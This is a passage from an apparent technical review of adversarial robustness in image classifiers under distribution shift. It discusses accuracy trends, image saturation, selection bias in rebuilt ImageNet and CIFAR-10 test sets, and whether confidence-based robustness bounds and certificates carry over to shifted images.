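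A network can also label shifted images well but have little or no robustness on them, so accuracy on new images is poor evidence of robustness, even in recent models. CARD-Deck, the top method on a leaderboard for corrupted images, had 83.5% ordinary accuracy under the CIFAR-10 shifts but 0.5% robust accuracy. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) adapted CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to ImageNet in several ways and found the same pattern. WiSE-FT, which keeps the model close to its original weights, preserved accuracy on images from other sources but had 0% accuracy under a PGD attack of up to 4/255. TeCoA, a form of adversarial training, made the model more robust but reduced its average accuracy on other sources to 38%. The method proposed by Chopra and colleagues kept 57% average accuracy on other sources and had 22.4% accuracy under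 attack.

Not every shift makes attacks more effective. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested printed-patch attacks on systems that locate objects in driving scenes. On scenes from a new source, the attacks succeeded more often against some systems and less often against others. The kind of failure changed more than the success rate. One system missed the object altogether in 56.7% of the original scenes but in only 4.6% of the new ones, where its remaining failures were mostly wrong positions or wrong objects, which are harder for the rest of the vehicle's software to notice.

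### Predicting robustness under shift

Across models, robust accuracy on the original images predicts robust accuracy on shifted images well. For most shifts, a straight line explains more than 90% of the variation between models. An evaluator who has the line for a shift can therefore estimate a new model's robust accuracy under that shift without attacking any shifted images. On CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy showed no clear relation to robust accuracy under shift, so it can't replace robust accuracy as the predictor.

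Fitting the line normally requires labelled images from the new source, but it may be possible to do without them. Li and colleagues measured how often pairs of models agreed on attacked images, which requires no labels. Agreement on the original images predicted agreement on shifted ones with an R² of 0.99 for a new CIFAR-10 test set and 0.95 for impulse noise.

The lines also suggest how far current training methods can go. For a model with perfect robust accuracy on the original images, they predict robust accuracy under shift of about 66% for CIFAR-10 with the L-infinity limit, 71% with the Euclidean limit and 43% for ImageNet. These figures extrapolate well beyond the best existing models, so they are more useful as a warning about the limits of current methods than as forecasts. For fog on ImageNet, a model that gains ten points of robust accuracy on clear photographs gains only about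 one point on foggy ones.

Most techniques in the benchmark move a model along the line rather than above it. For example, adding generated images to the training data of one CIFAR-10 model raised its robust accuracy by 9.0 points on the original images and 6.9 points on shifted ones, close to what the line predicts.

The relation is weaker for artistic renditions, noise, fog and contrast, and it weakens further when the regression leaves out the worst models. The exceptions are mostly high-performing models, which are the ones people would want to use. In the most extreme case, the robust accuracy of a network trained with a method called HAT fell by 46 points under Gaussian noise, from about 61% to about 15%, while the average loss was 9 points. Three other networks trained with HAT did not have this problem, so the method alone cannot be the cause. Networks trained with two kinds of data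 augmentation, AutoAugment and IDBH, consistently had the same weakness. Evaluators who use Gaussian noise to enlarge a validation sample should be especially careful with such networks.

Even a line that fits very well is too imprecise to check a lower bound. An error of one percentage point in its prediction amounts to 100 images in 10,000, whereas the whole-curve guarantee with PGD permits about one violation per step.

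Robustness to artificial shifts is also a poor guide to robustness to natural ones. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested the ordinary accuracy of 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They measured each model's effective robustness, which is its accuracy on shifted images minus the accuracy the line predicts. Models that did well on artificial corruptions often had little or no effective robustness to natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main way to improve effective robustness, though it didn't always work.

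Adversarial training helped in one natural setting, where models were tested on the worst of several nearly identical video frames. On one video dataset, adversarially trained models were 6.7 points above the line on average. But the ResNet50 models among them lost less accuracy because they had less to begin with, and they were still 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network without adversarial training.

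### Image processing that preserves the content

Changes to images that hardly matter to a person can have a large effect on robustness. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues made versions of CIFAR-10 with pixel values pushed towards 0 or 1, a change they called saturation, and trained new networks on each version.

With adversarial training, moderately strong saturation raised robust accuracy from 43.2% to 79.7%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. Pushing pixel values towards the middle of their range reduced robust accuracy to 33.0% and left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. On MNIST, blurring the sharp black-and-white digits made robustness much harder to achieve, though networks with standard training classified the blurred digits about as well as the originals.

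The two-pixel image from the first section illustrates one possible reason. Its pixels have brightnesses of 0.6 and 0.3, so its robustness radius is 0.15. Full saturation would change them to 1 and 0 and raise the radius to 0.5. The correct answer would still be "left is brighter", but an attacker would have to change the pixels more than three times as much. A limit of 8/255 is therefore a stricter test for a dull image than for a vivid one.

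Ding and colleagues also measured how often an attack changed the network's prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct. This rate is the share of images whose robustness radius is below the limit, so it is closer to the lower-bound curve than robust accuracy is. On CIFAR-10, the rate kept improving at saturation levels where robust accuracy had stopped rising.

A milder change, gamma mapping, raises every pixel value to a fixed power, which is similar to adjusting a photo's exposure. It barely affected the ordinary accuracy of networks with standard training, but both the ordinary and robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks varied a lot.

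These experiments show that a robustness figure depends on how the images were prepared. If the validation images and the images in use pass through different camera software, stable accuracy isn't enough to conclude that the bound still holds. The experiments don't show what happens when a network trained on normal photographs receives saturated ones, because each network was trained and tested on the same kind of images.

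### Selection bias in rebuilt test sets

The way researchers choose new images can also create an apparent shift. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* describes a new ImageNet test set built by the team that rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test set. They collected photographs from the same website and a similar period as the original images, then asked at least ten paid annotators per photograph whether it showed the intended object. A photograph's selection frequency is the share of annotators who said yes.

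Accuracy varied by about 14 points across three test sets built from the same pool of photographs, even though all three had correct labels and an average selection frequency above 70%.

| How they chose photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original set |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original set's selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
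| The ten with the highest selection frequency in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The first set was meant to be the fair comparison, because the original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71. Its result seemed to show that models lose nearly 12 points on new photographs of the same difficulty.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the difficulty was not the same. They explain the problem with two piles of coins. One pile contains rigged coins that always land heads, and the other contains fair coins. Someone tosses each fair coin ten times and keeps those that land heads every time. Of 10,240 fair coins, about ten will pass. These have the same record as the rigged coins, but they are still fair, so about half of their next tosses will be tails.

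Ten annotators give only a rough measure of how clear a photograph is. Most photographs in the unfiltered pool were less clear than the original ImageNet images, so a high score was more likely to be due to chance for a photograph from the pool than for an original image with the same score. In a simple model of this process, 29% of the images in the resulting set are effectively unfiltered with ten annotators, and 9% with 40.

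Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new annotators and found an average selection frequency of 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the supposedly matched ones. Adjusting for these new frequencies reduced the accuracy gap between the two sets from 11.7 to 5.7 points. The frequencies were still somewhat noisy, and correcting for that noise reduced the gap to 4.6 points with one method and 3.6 ± 1.5 points with another. The remaining gap may be due to a real shift between the two sets or to years of tuning on the original images.

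Both studies concern ordinary accuracy, and nobody seems to have made the same correction for robust accuracy. The matched ImageNet set is one of the natural shifts in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, so selection may explain part of the loss of robustness there too. Selection certainly explains part of the loss on another of their sets, ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen because ResNet-50 networks misclassified them.

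An evaluator who collects new images to test a robustness bound may select images that are less clear than the validation images, then mistakenly attribute the resulting violations to a distribution shift. She can avoid this by having one group of annotators select the images and another check that they are as clear as the validation images.

### Why lower average robustness need not violate the bound

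The lower-bound curve allows images with low confidence to be fragile. If a shift lowers both confidence and robustness, average robustness can fall sharply without any image violating the bound. Violations can also occur without a drop in average robustness.

Suppose 80% of validation images are clear, each with a confidence of 0.95 and a radius of 0.05. The other 20% are hazy, each with a confidence of 0.60 and a radius of 0.02. The curve is 0.02 for confidences up to 0.60, and 0.05 for confidences above 0.60 and up to 0.95. The table compares two new sources, assuming the classifier labels every image correctly.

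| Source | Clear images | Hazy images | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Images that violate the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation images | 80%, radius 0.05 | 20%, radius 0.02 | 80% | 0% |
| More haze | 40%, radius 0.05 | 60%, radius 0.02 | 40% | 0% |
| Clear images become more fragile | 80%, radius 0.04 | 20%, radius 0.02 | 80% | 80% |

In the hazier source, robust accuracy halves and the bound holds. In the last source, robust accuracy does not change because 0.04 is still above 8/255 (about 0.031), but every clear image violates the bound.

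A change in contrast could produce something like the last row. Suppose a classifier first rescales every image to a standard brightness and contrast. If a camera halves the contrast, the rescaled image is the same as before, and so are the label and the confidence. But rescaling now enlarges any perturbation of the camera's image twice as much as before, so the robustness radius is half what it was (ignoring the limits on pixel values). Any image whose radius was less than twice the bound now violates it, and measuring accuracy and confidence would not reveal the violation.

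A change in class proportions is much less dangerous than fog or a new camera. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) lists it as a source of misleading confidence, because a classifier's scores reflect how common each class was in training. But if the images within each class stay the same, so do their confidences and radii. Suppose cats rise from 10% to 30% of images and the other classes shrink in proportion. The probability that an image falls in an empty corner of the chart can at most triple, and a permitted failure rate of 1% among confident images would rise to at most 3.8%. An evaluator who knows the new proportions can therefore adjust the guarantee without measuring more images, which is not possible for the other two changes.

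### A measurement that would settle the question

To check whether a bound still holds under a shift, an evaluator has to measure the confidence and robustness radius of each shifted image and count violations, as on an ordinary test split.

No published study seems to have done this. The closest is *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024), which compares each image's distance to a label change with its logit margin, the gap between the two highest scores before softmax. It uses adversarially trained networks and ordinary CIFAR-10 images. In some networks the margin is a good guide to the distance for every class, while in others it is unreliable to a degree that depends on the class. A bound based on confidence would probably be more informative for the first kind of network. Even there, a strong relation on ordinary images would not show that the relation holds on shifted images, as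 the contrast example illustrates.

The existing benchmark results can't answer the question either, since they report whether an attack within a fixed limit leads to a wrong label, and the curve requires radii and confidences. However, a small change to the procedure would provide a partial answer. The evaluator finds the lowest confidence at which her bound reaches 8/255. Among shifted images with at least that confidence, she counts how many predictions the attack can change within 8/255. If the bound carries over, the rate should stay below the permitted one. This tests only one corner of the chart, but it requires no new attack. (If her bound never reaches 8/255, she can use a smaller limit.)

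The choice of test set also affects how many images are left for estimating the failure rate. The rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set has 2,000 images, so a confidence level that 1% of images reach would leave about 20. CINIC, another of the benchmark's sources, has 70,000 test images taken from ImageNet and reduced to the size of CIFAR-10's. The same confidence level would leave about 700 of them, close to the 800 needed to distinguish a 2% failure rate from a 1% rate. Fewer will remain if the shift also makes the network less confident.

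Each corrupted image has a clean original, so the evaluator can plot both versions and join them with an arrow. An arrow that points down and to the left shows a loss of both robustness and confidence, which may be harmless. If many arrows point straight down, robustness is falling without a loss of confidence, and the bound may not hold.

### Certificates that include the shift

A robustness radius covers small changes to an image, but real photographs usually differ from one another in other ways. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) makes this point about certificates based on random noise, which cover changes equally in every direction. It proposes noise that follows the differences between neighbouring images in the dataset, so that the certificate extends further in those directions.

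Statistical guarantees can also fail to cover images from other sources. Zargarbashi and colleagues allow an attacker to change the new image in any way within the limit, but the image before the attack must be exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that any order of the images is equally likely. Their guarantee therefore covers an attacked photograph from the same source as the calibration images, but generally not a photograph from a different source, even if nobody has attacked it.

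Another approach is to include the expected shift in the verification. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) trained a generative model to produce versions of an image with more fog or different brightness. A verification tool then checks whether the classifier gives the correct label to every version within a chosen range. If the check fails, the tool returns a counterexample, which a person can inspect to see whether the error comes from the classifier or the generative model.

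Such a proof covers only generated versions of one image, which are only as realistic as the generator can make them. But an evaluator could combine it with a lower-bound curve, because the ε-net theorem works for any number that an oracle can measure. The smallest amount of generated fog that changes the label would replace the robustness radius. The resulting bound would cover new images from the original source with fog added up to that amount, but not photographs that differ in other ways, such as those from a camera with lower contrast.
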